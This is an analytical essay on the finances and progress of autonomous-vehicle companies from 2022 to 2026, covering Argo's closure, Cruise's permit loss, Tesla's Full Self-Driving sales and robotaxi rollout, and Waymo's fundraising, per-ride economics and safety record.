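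Urmson's options included selling Aurora to Apple or Microsoft, selling its laser-sensor business for $500 million to $1 billion, and buying struggling competitors that still had $150 million to $300 million in cash. He also considered cutting up to 150 jobs and ending free lunches. Food service cost $21 million a year, nearly six times the revenue analysts later expected for 2025. Aurora stayed independent, but the fall in its value also hurt Uber. With Aurora valued below $3 billion, even an undiluted 26% stake was worth less than $800 million, half the gain Uber had recorded in 2021.

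### The winter of 2022

Other listed companies did about as badly. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) cited a count of 14 autonomous-technology companies that had gone public in the previous couple of years, whose valuations had fallen by an average of 81%. Velodyne, whose laser sensor had helped cars finish DARPA's Urban Challenge, was down 95%, and the trucking company Embark was down 97%.

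On October 6, 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek published *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. The most prominent former optimist in the article was Anthony Levandowski, who now automated trucks at quarries and similar sites and thought the whole robotaxi and robot-truck industry had almost no revenue. In Oreskovic's summary of the article, engineers could never predict every odd situation on the road, so the cars would stay in testing until computers could reason somewhat like humans.

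That is a strong objection to level 5. It is weaker against a level 4 taxi, which does not need a prepared answer to every situation. People also meet situations that nobody taught them to handle. The taxi has to detect when it is in trouble and stop safely, and do so rarely enough that the service still works. In 2022 Waymo was already carrying passengers around Phoenix without safety drivers, which was evidence that this could be done. Hetzner reported that Cruise had started running cars without drivers in San Francisco that February and hoped for $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade.

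Some who replied agreed that the industry was in trouble. Oreskovic compared the slump to the "winter" in artificial intelligence research in the 1970s, and predicted that the believers would "eventually be proved right", perhaps after a long wait. Waymo announced that same month that Los Angeles would be its next city. The pessimists were right about most of the companies, but Waymo's later growth showed that the technology could work, at least in limited areas. Levandowski's complaint about revenue was also fair at the time, and having a working car did not resolve it.

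Oreskovic said the next thing to watch was whether a large technology company or carmaker would give up. Ford did so eight days later.

### Ford closes Argo

On October 26, 2022, Ford announced that Argo AI, the Pittsburgh company it had backed since 2017, would shut down. Ford and Volkswagen, Argo's other main owner, offered jobs to some of Argo's more than 2,000 employees. Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion, which left it with a loss of $827 million for the quarter.

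The two main reasons Ford gave were that Argo had failed to attract new investors and that Ford now thought profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Jim Farley, its chief executive, added that Ford might not need to create the technology itself. Lyft had come to a similar conclusion. Ford moved its spending to driver assistance and level 3 systems, which it could sell in its own cars within a few years, though Farley said he still believed in level 4.

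Much of Ford's $2.7 billion charge in 2022 canceled an earlier profit on paper. In 2020, when Volkswagen bought into Argo at a high valuation, Ford had recorded a $3.5 billion gain on its own stake. Ford also lost the cash it had put into Argo over the years, but the size of the charge does not show how much that was.

### Where the $100 billion came from

Farley told investors that by one estimate more than $100 billion had gone into level 4 driving, and that nobody had found a profitable business model at scale. Less than three weeks earlier, Businessweek had attributed the same figure to the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey's figures on this kind of investment are totals of the money investors put into companies in the field.

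That amount differs from the cost of developing the cars for much the same reasons as the Brookings total of $80 billion does, and it can also include cash that the companies have not yet spent.

A rough check suggests that $100 billion is too high for development alone, and that tens of billions is a safer estimate. The Information counted at least $16 billion in development spending by the beginning of 2020. To reach $100 billion by the end of 2022, the industry would have needed to spend another $84 billion in three years. Cruise, one of the biggest spenders, lost about $4 billion in that time, so it would have taken about 21 companies of its size. The Information's count missed some companies, especially in China, but their spending was probably too small to close the gap.

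### Cruise loses its permit

General Motors had taken the opposite course from Ford. It removed Dan Ammann as Cruise's chief executive in December 2021. According to Hetzner, Ammann was thought to want a stock market listing and to have resisted Mary Barra's wish to use Cruise's technology in General Motors' other cars. Kyle Vogt replaced him and ruled out a listing for the time being. To compete for engineers without a listing, Cruise offered staff a new kind of equity they could turn into cash at regular intervals.

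In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the night of October 2, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street downtown and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, and she was seriously hurt.

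After stopping, the car made a maneuver that was meant to make it safe but caused much of the harm. A human driver would almost certainly have checked where the woman was before moving again.

Cruise then misled regulators. Its staff knew that the car had dragged her when they met California officials the next day, but did not mention it. The Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to let the video show the dragging, that a poor internet connection had interfered with it, and that nobody explained what the officials might have missed. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude toward regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had also filed a false report with federal safety officials.

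On October 24, 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped all its driverless cars across the country two days later. Vogt resigned in November, and in December Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise's known state and federal penalties came to about $2.1 million, less than a third of its average daily loss in 2023. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more, because it was still paying for a large organization that could no longer sell driverless rides.

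### General Motors stops paying

On December 10, 2024, General Motors said it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxis. It blamed growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand the service. It planned to move Cruise's engineers onto driver assistance for its own cars, including Super Cruise, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

Cruise had operating losses of about $1.9 billion in 2022 and $2.7 billion in 2023, according to General Motors' annual reports. Its losses from 2017 to 2024 totaled more than $10 billion. That excludes the price General Motors paid for Cruise in 2016, the $2.1 billion it paid SoftBank in 2022 and the cost of winding the service down. But outside investors had covered some of the losses. Microsoft, which had invested in 2021 at a valuation of about $30 billion, said it would record a charge of about $800 million.

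The collision only partly explains why General Motors stopped funding Cruise. General Motors kept paying for 14 months afterward, and Cruise had resumed test drives in several cities with safety drivers. But Cruise had lost a year while Waymo was adding riders, and it would have needed billions of dollars more to catch up. Although General Motors had bought Cruise in 2016 partly out of fear of falling behind, by 2024 Cruise was so far behind that this was a reason to stop spending.

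### Apple's unannounced car

Apple had given up on its car ten months earlier, after working on it since about 2014 without ever announcing it. Its most ambitious plan was for a car with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Bloomberg, Apple later scaled this back to a car that would drive itself only on highways, and then to one with driver assistance much like Tesla's.

In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that Apple had told the nearly 2,000 people on its car project that it was over, and would move many of them to generative AI. The New York Times put the cost at more than $10 billion over a decade, about as much as Cruise's losses. Apple never confirmed a figure. It spent about $30 billion on research in its 2023 financial year, so an average of $1 billion a year for the car was a small part of its spending, and shareholders had no separately reported losses to object to.

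## Tesla sells a self-driving option in advance, 2016 to 2026

While Apple paid for its secret car out of its profits, Tesla charged customers for self-driving years before it could deliver it. On October 19, 2016, Elon Musk told reporters on a conference call that every new Tesla had "the hardware necessary for Level 5 autonomy", meaning it could one day drive itself anywhere a person could. He said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls or plugging in the charger (Brown, 2021, *Tesla Full Self-Driving reveal, 5 years on*).

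Tesla was making about 2,000 cars a week. Each new car had eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors, a forward-facing radar and a computer about 40 times as powerful as the previous one. *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) reported that Musk said Tesla still had to validate the software and win regulators' approval. He expressed no such doubt about the hardware, although nobody knew what equipment a level 5 car would need, because nobody had built one.

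### What buyers paid for

Unlocking self-driving would cost $8,000 on a new car, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *All new Teslas will come with self-driving hardware, Musk says*. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, cost $3,000 on existing cars. At first the new cars did less than the old ones because they lacked automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping. Tesla planned to add these features through software updates. Musk expected the new cars to catch up in two or three months, but it took closer to six.

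Jessica Caldwell, an analyst at the car-shopping site Edmunds, said that buying a self-driving car before the law allowed self-driving was a "vanity purchase". In October 2020 Tesla began giving some customers a test version that could drive from one place to another while the driver watched. That December it told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were closer to level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it. Someone who paid for the option in 2016 had waited at least four years for better driver assistance. By 2021 the option cost $10,000.

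### How Tesla books the money

A company cannot count a payment as revenue until it delivers what the customer paid for. Until then, it records the payment as deferred revenue, a debt it settles with a product instead of cash.

Suppose a customer pays $8,000 for the option, and Tesla judges that the features already working are worth $5,000. Tesla receives all $8,000 on the first day, but it reports $5,000 as revenue and $3,000 as deferred revenue. If an update two years later delivers half of what is missing, Tesla moves $1,500 into revenue, which raises its reported profit that quarter without bringing in any new cash.

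Tesla (2025) reported $3.87 billion of this kind of deferred revenue in its annual report for 2025, up from $3.60 billion a year earlier. The figure also covers internet connections, free charging and software updates, so only part of it was for self-driving features, and Tesla did not say how much. It expected to count $904 million of the total as revenue during 2026.

This figure leaves out money Tesla had already recognized as revenue, so customers had paid more in total. At the end of 2025 nearly 1.1 million customers had paid for Full Self-Driving (FSD), almost 70% of them upfront, according to VectorShift, a site that summarizes earnings calls. If those roughly 770,000 upfront buyers paid an average of $8,000, Tesla collected about $6.2 billion from them, nearly twice what Waymo raised in its first outside funding round. Unlike Waymo's investors, Tesla's customers received no shares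 or board seats for their money, and they had no claim on the profits if robotaxis succeeded.

Advance payments were never Tesla's main source of money. Even the full $3.87 billion was less than 9% of the cash and short-term investments Tesla held at the end of 2025, and would have covered about two quarters of its research spending.

Tesla has since stopped selling the option for a single payment in most markets, according to AskFuzz, another site that covers company results. Subscribers pay monthly for what the software can do now and can cancel, so Tesla now bears much of the risk that its early customers took. The product is now called "FSD (Supervised)", and Tesla tells shareholders in its reports that the product "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

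### A million robotaxis

In April 2019 Tesla held an investor event called Autonomy Day. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Has Been Promising Self-Driving Cars For 10 Years* quotes Musk's forecast that by the middle of 2020 more than a million Teslas would have the necessary hardware and be so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". He also promised a million robotaxis in 2020 and said owners could send their own cars out to earn fares.

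This forecast combined two predictions. Tesla knew how fast its factories were growing, so it had a basis for predicting when a million suitable cars would be on the road. Making those cars safe without a driver was a research problem that no company had solved on that scale. Putting both predictions in one sentence made the second seem more credible.

The plan was financially attractive because Tesla's customers would already have paid the tens of billions of dollars that a fleet of a million cars costs. A software update would then turn their cars into taxis.

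A few weeks after the event, Tesla raised money to fix a cash shortage. Much of it came from convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares if the share price rises far enough. Brown, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the whole sum as a sale of $3 billion in stock.

Tesla had a strong reason to want optimistic investors that month, because at a lower share price it would have had to sell more of the company to raise the same amount. But the forecast does not seem to have pushed the price up. Tesla reported a large loss two days after the event and sold the new shares for less than its stock had traded at just before the event. Critics can fairly claim only that the price might have fallen further without the forecast.

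### Cameras and customers' miles

Waymo's cars rely on lasers and detailed maps, while a Tesla estimates distances from camera images using neural networks, which are programs that learn from large numbers of examples. In 2021 Musk defended Tesla's approach by pointing out that "Humans drive with eyes and biological neural nets." This shows that eyes and a good enough brain can drive a car, but not that Tesla's software could get as much out of an image as a person does. It also gives no reason to leave out a sensor that would make the job easier.

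The better argument for cameras was cost. If laser sensors add $10,000 to the price of a car, a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year for five years spreads that over 250,000 miles, or 4 cents a mile, which a taxi company can afford. A carmaker selling to the public has to add the whole $10,000 to the sticker price, for a feature that doesn't work yet. Across the roughly 1.65 million cars Tesla made in 2025, that would come to about $16.5 billion. With cameras, Tesla could fit every car with the equipment and charge only the customers who wanted the software.

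Doing without detailed maps had a similar appeal. Nobody would have to survey a city before the cars could drive there, so the same software could in principle work on any road, which is what a private owner wants and what level 5 requires.

Customers also supplied the test miles. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, said in October 2025 that they had driven more than six billion miles with the supervised system, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Paying test drivers $20 an hour to cover that distance at an average of 30 miles per hour would have cost $4 billion. Over that distance, a situation that comes up once in 100 million miles would have occurred about 60 times. Waymo's whole fleet, at its late-2018 pace, would have encountered it once in 11 years.

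The total overstates how useful those miles are. To learn from a rare event, Tesla has to notice it, save the recording and work out what the car should have done. Almost all the miles also had a person at the wheel who might have prevented a crash, so they provide little direct evidence of how the cars would do alone.

The bet also tied Tesla to equipment it had already sold. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, told Brown in 2021 that the 2016 hardware claim "was a lie five years ago and remains a lie today". Tesla had already upgraded the computer twice, and Abuelsamid expected it to need another upgrade just to reach level 4. He said Musk had "painted [Tesla] into a corner", because adding new kinds of sensor would amount to admitting that earlier buyers would never get what they had paid for, and would invite lawsuits.

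Abuelsamid could not know whether Musk believed the claim, so "lie" goes too far, but Tesla's own upgrades show that the claim was wrong. Tesla also dropped the radar and ultrasonic sensors that Musk had presented as part of the level 5 package, and by July 2025 it described its approach as "a camera-only architecture" (Tesla, 2025). In 2026 owners of cars with an older computer received v14 lite, a cut-down version of the newest software that they still have to supervise. Yet in October 2025 Musk had told investors that Tesla had "millions of cars" that a software update would make fully self-driving, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

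### The robotaxi service

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with an employee inside to monitor it. Musk had hoped to reach half the US population by the end of the year. In October he cut the goal to eight to ten cities, according to Longport, a brokerage app. At the end of the year Tesla was operating in two areas, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

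It moved faster in 2026. The table draws mainly on Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) and Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026).

| Area | Rides without a human monitor |
|---|---|
| Austin | Some from January 2026, apparently all by August |
| Dallas and Houston | From April 2026 |
| Miami, Orlando and Tampa | From July 2026 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | None as of July 2026; a safety driver in every car |
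| Phoenix and Las Vegas | In preparation as of July 2026 |

Tesla does not publish how many of its robotaxis run without a monitor. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the whole fleet had passed 1,300 cars by December 2, 2026. That count comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies partly on riders' sightings, and includes the supervised cars in California. Most of the fleet is in Texas and Florida, where Tesla operates without monitors.

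Counts of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, also help estimate how many Tesla cars carry passengers with no monitor. The Cybercab joined the Austin service on September 3. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 of them in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). The number of Tesla cars carrying passengers with no monitor is probably between about 500 and 1,300. Waymo had about 2,500 cars at the start of the year.

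The mileage figures are also hard to interpret. On September 3 Tesla announced that its cars had driven a million miles without monitors, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By the end of the month the total was nearly two million. On December 2 Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles but did not say whether that included supervised driving. If all those miles were unsupervised, the fleet had averaged almost 900,000 a week since the end of September, more than three times its rate during that month. A fleet of 1,300 cars could do that by driving about 100 miles per car per day, so the claim is possible, but a person may well have been supervising for some of the miles.

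Tesla now has a working level 4 service. Much like Waymo, it started with employees in the cars, removed them in one city and then expanded to other cities. Privately owned Teslas remain at level 2. Executives said on the October 2026 earnings call that some customers' cars would be able to drive unsupervised from about mid-2027, according to the Chinese report *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招* (郭, 2026).

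Musk said on the same call that outside customers might be able to buy a Cybercab by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use it. If both dates hold, an owner would wait about six months for software that can drive the car, and could not drive it herself in the meantime.

### Regulators, courts and the name

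The Cybercab also raises a legal question, because US safety standards assume that a car has controls for a driver. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for permission to run its cars and got it in July 2026. Tesla instead certified the Cybercab itself (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

NHTSA opened an audit on the day the Cybercab entered service. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars and will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) points out that the public version of its reply contains no information. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge Tesla's case. An adverse finding could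 take much of the driverless fleet off the road.

Officials have also objected to the names Tesla uses for its driver assistance. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had misled buyers. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension. In October 2026 it dropped the "Self-Driving" name in Europe to satisfy regulators there.

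Buyers have had less success in court. A federal judge in California ruled in 2025 that thousands of them could sue together over Tesla's claim that cars built since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. On October 16, 2026, an appeals court threw out that ruling, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The three judges said the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the claim, and did not decide whether the claim was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

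The ruling affects the size of the claims Tesla could face, because few people will pay a lawyer to recover $8,000 on their own. Tesla would face about $6 billion in claims if 770,000 upfront buyers could each claim that much, but tens of millions if only a few thousand sued separately.

### Musk's pay

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Its goals include a million robotaxis in operation and ten million active FSD subscriptions. The award was also about his voting power, since Musk had said he was uneasy about building a "robot army" at Tesla without strong influence over the company.

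Musk's award is stricter than Google's bonus plan for its car engineers, which depended on the project's valuation. To earn a block of shares, he has to reach both a target for Tesla's market value and an operating goal, such as a large fleet.

Tesla's fleet of 1,300 robotaxis is only 0.13% of the one-million goal. The company is closer to the subscription goal, with 1.74 million subscriptions at the end of September 2026, up 67% in a year, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. That count includes people who paid once, years ago. More than 75% of new Teslas in North America now come with a subscription, up from just over 55% a quarter earlier. Better software may explain part of that increase, but the award also gives Musk a reason to prefer many cheap subscriptions to fewer expensive ones.

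### Did the promises hold up the share price?

Critics argue that Musk's forecasts served mainly to support Tesla's shares. On October 21, 2026, Tesla's share price was about $386, valuing the company at roughly $1.25 trillion. It had earned about $3.2 billion over the previous four quarters, so investors were paying nearly 390 times its annual profit. At 15 times profit, the multiple in the earlier valuation example, Tesla would be worth $48 billion. Nearly all of its value therefore depends on businesses that earn little or nothing so far. These include robotaxis and humanoid robots, and Musk has been promising robotaxis the longest.

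Tesla's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was 56% lower than a year earlier as the company spent more on AI and robots, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*. Such a drop would alarm shareholders at most carmakers, but Tesla's accept it because they expect the company to become something larger than a carmaker.

The critics also point to Musk's record. After the coast-to-coast drive did not happen in 2017, he said in February 2018 that it was three to six months away. In July 2020 he said he expected the basic functions of level 5 to be complete that year. In January 2021 he said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive more reliably than a person by December. A former Tesla engineer testified that he had helped stage the 2016 video of a Tesla driving itself, and that Musk knew. Tesla released the video the same week it began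 selling the option.

Musk's defenders can argue that he has acted as if he believes in the goal. He warned in 2016 about validation and regulators. He has kept spending on the technology for ten years, while Ford, Uber and General Motors gave up, and Tesla's research spending rose 69% in the year to September 2026. If he cared only about the share price, he could have stopped at driver assistance, which was already selling well.

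The software has also improved greatly. In 2016 the new Teslas could not yet keep to a lane. Ten years later, Teslas carry passengers around six metropolitan areas with nobody to take over. Customers have noticed the improvement, and Musk said in 2026 that many of them were really buying self-driving "with a car attached". He has an interest in saying so, but the rise in subscriptions supports him.

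Musk's deadlines for self-driving have nearly all been too early, by years, and he kept setting new ones in the same way after each miss. Sincerity alone does not explain this, because an honest forecaster facing a hard problem should sometimes be too pessimistic. The pattern fits someone who believed in the goal and also gained from announcing that it was near, as one would expect such a person to err towards early dates. Optimistic forecasts brought in option payments and helped to keep investors patient, while missed deadlines did Tesla little harm until buyers began to sue.

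## Waymo expands and borrows, 2024 to 2026

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Tesla carried its first paying passengers in Austin that June. Waymo had outlasted Uber's program, Argo and Cruise, and in 2026 it raised $16 billion from shareholders and borrowed another $5 billion. Its cars clearly work well enough to attract riders, but it is harder to tell whether the rides make money, because Alphabet still does not publish Waymo's accounts.

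### More cars, fewer rides per car

In February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September it opened in Las Vegas, its 15th US city according to *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto 2026) gives 13 operating areas, probably because some neighboring cities share an area.

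| 2026 | US areas or cities | Cars | Rides a week | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 6 | about 2,500 | more than 400,000 | about 23 |
| June | 10 | about 3,900 | about 500,000 | about 18 |
| October and November | 15 | about 4,000 | more than 500,000 | about 18 |

Waymo's fleet grew by about 60% from February to October, while weekly rides grew by roughly a quarter. Some of this gap is normal for a company entering new cities, where it needs enough cars to keep waiting times short before many people have tried the service. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides from May to late July, which made longer trips less attractive. But an idle car costs nearly as much as a busy one, so a lasting fall in rides per car would make it harder to earn a profit.

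Waymo is also behind its own timetable. In February it said the new money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine, all in the US, and listed 15 more American cities as "up next". It has since announced plans to enter Munich in 2027 and Singapore in 2028.

Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It would have to add about 1,100 cars a month, compared with about 160 a month so far in 2026. In 2018, Waymo planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, so it would reach that number about seven years late. At 18 rides per car per day, the fleet would provide 360,000 rides a day, a little over a third of the million a day Waymo promised in 2018.

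### Who set the price of Waymo

Waymo's expansion began with a $5.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Alphabet led the round, and Silver Lake, T. Rowe Price and Fidelity, all shareholders since 2020, invested again, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo reportedly seeking to raise $15B+ at $110B valuation* (2025). A Bloomberg report quoted in Briefly's *Waymo seeking about $16 billion near $110 billion valuation* put Waymo's value at more than $45 billion.

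In February 2026, Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, or $110 billion without the new cash. The investment firms Sequoia Capital, DST Global and Dragoneer led the round, but Bloomberg reported that about $13 billion would come from Alphabet.

Alphabet's money is weak evidence that Waymo was worth the price. Alphabet already controlled the company, so if it overpaid for new shares, most of the benefit went to the existing shares, which were largely its own. The roughly $3 billion from other investors, which bought about 2.4% of Waymo, is better evidence because they would lose whatever they overpaid.

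Buying at $110 billion, those outsiders needed Waymo to be almost certain to succeed if they wanted a return of 15% a year. In the earlier worked example, certain success is worth $112 billion to such an investor, so on the same assumptions a price of $110 billion requires a 98% chance of success. An investor content with 10% a year would need about a 57% chance. Both are far above the 10% chance that justified SoftBank's price for Cruise in 2018. Some of that confidence was earned, because Waymo was already carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week, while Cruise had no commercial service when SoftBank invested. But the example also assumes a 20% profit margin, which no robotaxi company has shown it can earn.

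### What a lender has to believe

On October 8, 2026, Waymo announced its first loan, $5 billion from a group led by the bond manager Pimco and the investment firms Blackstone and Sixth Street. Waymo had first sought a little over $3 billion, so lenders were evidently keen. Steve Fieler, its chief financial officer, said borrowing would give the company more financial flexibility alongside the money from shareholders.

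If Waymo becomes enormous, its shareholders could make many times their money, while its lenders will get back $5 billion plus interest. Lenders can't rely on a big gain from one company to cover their losses on others, so they have to be fairly sure that each loan will be repaid.

Dina cites a Bloomberg report that Waymo will pay 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. Suppose the benchmark is 4%, which a lender could earn almost without risk. Waymo then pays 9.25%, or about $460 million a year. The extra interest makes up for a default risk of about 5% a year if the lenders would recover nothing after a default, or about 9% if they would recover half. A venture investor can accept far worse odds. The company in the earlier worked example was worth $5.6 billion with only a 5% chance of success.

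Waymo can repay its lenders without replacing the world's taxi drivers or making a profit soon, as long as it has money when payments fall due. Its shareholders would lose everything before the lenders lost anything. If Waymo's value fell by 85%, as Aurora's did in 2022, it would still be worth about $19 billion, nearly four times the $5 billion loan. Waymo couldn't use that value as cash, but Alphabet would have a strong reason to repay the loan rather than let creditors take over a company worth several times as much. At its third-quarter rate, Alphabet earns $5 billion in operating profit in about 11 days.

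Alphabet can borrow at a much lower interest rate than this loan carries, which suggests that it did not formally guarantee the loan. In September lenders also expected the loan to have no credit rating, an agency's grade of a borrower's ability to repay, according to 钛媒体's *Waymo据悉拟首次举债融资超30亿美元，Pimco、黑石等参与*, a Chinese news report. The loan is therefore good evidence that cautious investors expect Waymo to survive for several years with Alphabet's backing, but much weaker evidence that the taxi business is profitable.

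Borrowing at 9% may still cost Waymo less than selling shares. If it had sold $5 billion of new shares at February's valuation, the buyers would have received 3.8% of the company. If Waymo were ever worth $600 billion, that stake would be worth about $23 billion. Borrowing lets the existing owners keep it. But Waymo must pay interest even when a regulator or a storm takes its cars off the road, whereas shareholders can wait.

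DiMauro reports that Waymo will use some of the loan to enlarge its fleet. Waymo has not said what each car will cost. If the 16,000 additional cars cost $170,000 each, as Google's cars did in 2016, the total would be $2.7 billion. At $30,000 each, the price Google then hoped to reach, it would be $480 million. The true cost is probably well below the 2016 figure, because Waymo's newest car, the Ojai, is an electric vehicle made by the Chinese company Zeekr, and Waymo has designed its own chip for its cars. The loan would cover the cars at either price, but not years of losses as well.

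### What a ride might cost

Alphabet's Other Bets segment, which includes Waymo and other businesses, including the drone delivery company Wing, had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Alphabet says most of the revenue comes from autonomous rides and internet services, but it does not report how much comes from each.

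The combined figures for Other Bets still set upper limits for Waymo. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo gave about 6.5 million rides in the quarter. If it had earned all of Other Bets' revenue, it would have taken in $57 a ride. Other Bets spent $2.42 billion in total, so Waymo spent at most about $370 a ride, or about $600,000 per car for the three months.

The real figures must be lower, and most of the spending does not go toward giving rides. Waymo also pays engineers to improve the software and staff to prepare cities where it has no customers yet, and those costs barely change when one more person takes a ride. A rough example is more useful for understanding the economics of a single car.

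If a ride costs the passenger $20 and a car gives 18 rides a day, the car takes in about $131,000 a year. A $170,000 car that lasts five years costs $34,000 a year, which leaves about $97,000 for charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance, parking and the remote staff who help when a car gets stuck. Those expenses quite plausibly come to less than that, which would mean each car already covers its own costs.

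If each car clears $40,000 a year after all its own costs, expanding the fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 would not be enough by itself for Waymo as a whole to break even. The cars' contribution would rise from $160 million a year to $800 million, but Other Bets is losing $8.2 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Covering that loss would take about 205,000 cars beyond the existing fleet if the other costs stayed the same. Waymo could break even with fewer if it cut those costs by slowing its expansion or doing less research.

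Another reason for caution is that Other Bets' revenue rose by only 8% in a year, or about $28 million. Waymo gave roughly 2.7 million more rides in the third quarter than in an average quarter of 2025, an increase of about 70%. At $20 each, those extra rides would have added about $55 million. Either the other businesses in Other Bets took in less than before, or Waymo earned less than the assumed $20 per ride.

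Alphabet can afford the losses for now, since they came to about 5% of its operating profit. If the whole third-quarter loss were Waymo's and continued at that rate, the $21 billion that Waymo raised in 2026 would last about two and a half years, not counting spending on new cars. But Alphabet's shareholders have become less patient about spending in general. On October 29, its worst day since it went public in 2004, Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value. Analysts blamed the search business rather than Waymo, according to Hong, but the pressure gives Alphabet more reason to want lenders and outside shareholders to pay for the cars.

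### A higher valuation makes the losses bigger

Other Bets lost $7.5 billion in 2025, including a $2.1 billion charge for employee pay tied to Waymo's valuation, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai’s new $692 million compensation package* (Munis, 2026). When investors value Waymo more highly, its employees' awards become worth more, and the company has to record the increase as an expense, which deepens the reported loss.

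Waymo had about 2,500 employees in 2025, so the charge averaged around $840,000 per employee, though the awards surely varied widely. Google's first bonus plan for its car engineers had also depended on the project's valuation. This time outside investors have helped set the valuation, so employees have less reason to suspect their employer of choosing a low one.

Waymo's employees still need a way to turn their share awards into cash, because the shares do not trade on a stock exchange. On December 4, 2026, 东方财富网's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, said Waymo was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion. Blackstone and Sequoia were in early talks to lead the sale, and Waymo was considering raising about $500 million for it. The valuation would be 11% above February's, but the buyers would get less than 0.4% of the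 company, so the price would be weak evidence of what the rest is worth. The sale would not fund new cars, because the money would go to employees for shares they already hold.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now has a personal stake in Waymo's valuation too. In March 2026 Alphabet gave him a pay package worth up to $692 million over three years. Up to $260 million of it depends on how much Waymo's value per unit rises, and up to $90 million on Wing's. Measuring value per unit is sensible because Alphabet could raise Waymo's total valuation just by putting in more cash, but that alone wouldn't make each unit worth more.

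The award gives Pichai a reason to keep funding Waymo, which may be its purpose. But Pichai also runs Waymo's largest investor, and he now gains when Waymo's new shares are priced high. Outside investors limit this conflict of interest as long as they put in enough money to care about the price. This part of the package rewards a higher valuation alone, as the engineers' earlier plan did, unlike Elon Musk's award at Tesla.

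### Are the cars safer than people?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly 2,000 times the distance Google had covered with safety drivers when it announced its project in 2010. Waymo compared its crashes over those miles with the number that comparable human drivers would have had. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo found 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. There were 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

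Waymo's cars had about 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's figure includes crashes that other drivers caused.

City streets have more crashes per mile than freeways, so a taxi that drives mostly in cities has to be compared with people driving on similar streets. The weather has to be similar too, because Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service during the November storms, while many people had to keep driving. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or new to driving. A sober, experienced driver is already safer than that average, so riding in a Waymo instead of driving carefully herself reduces her risk by less than 82%.

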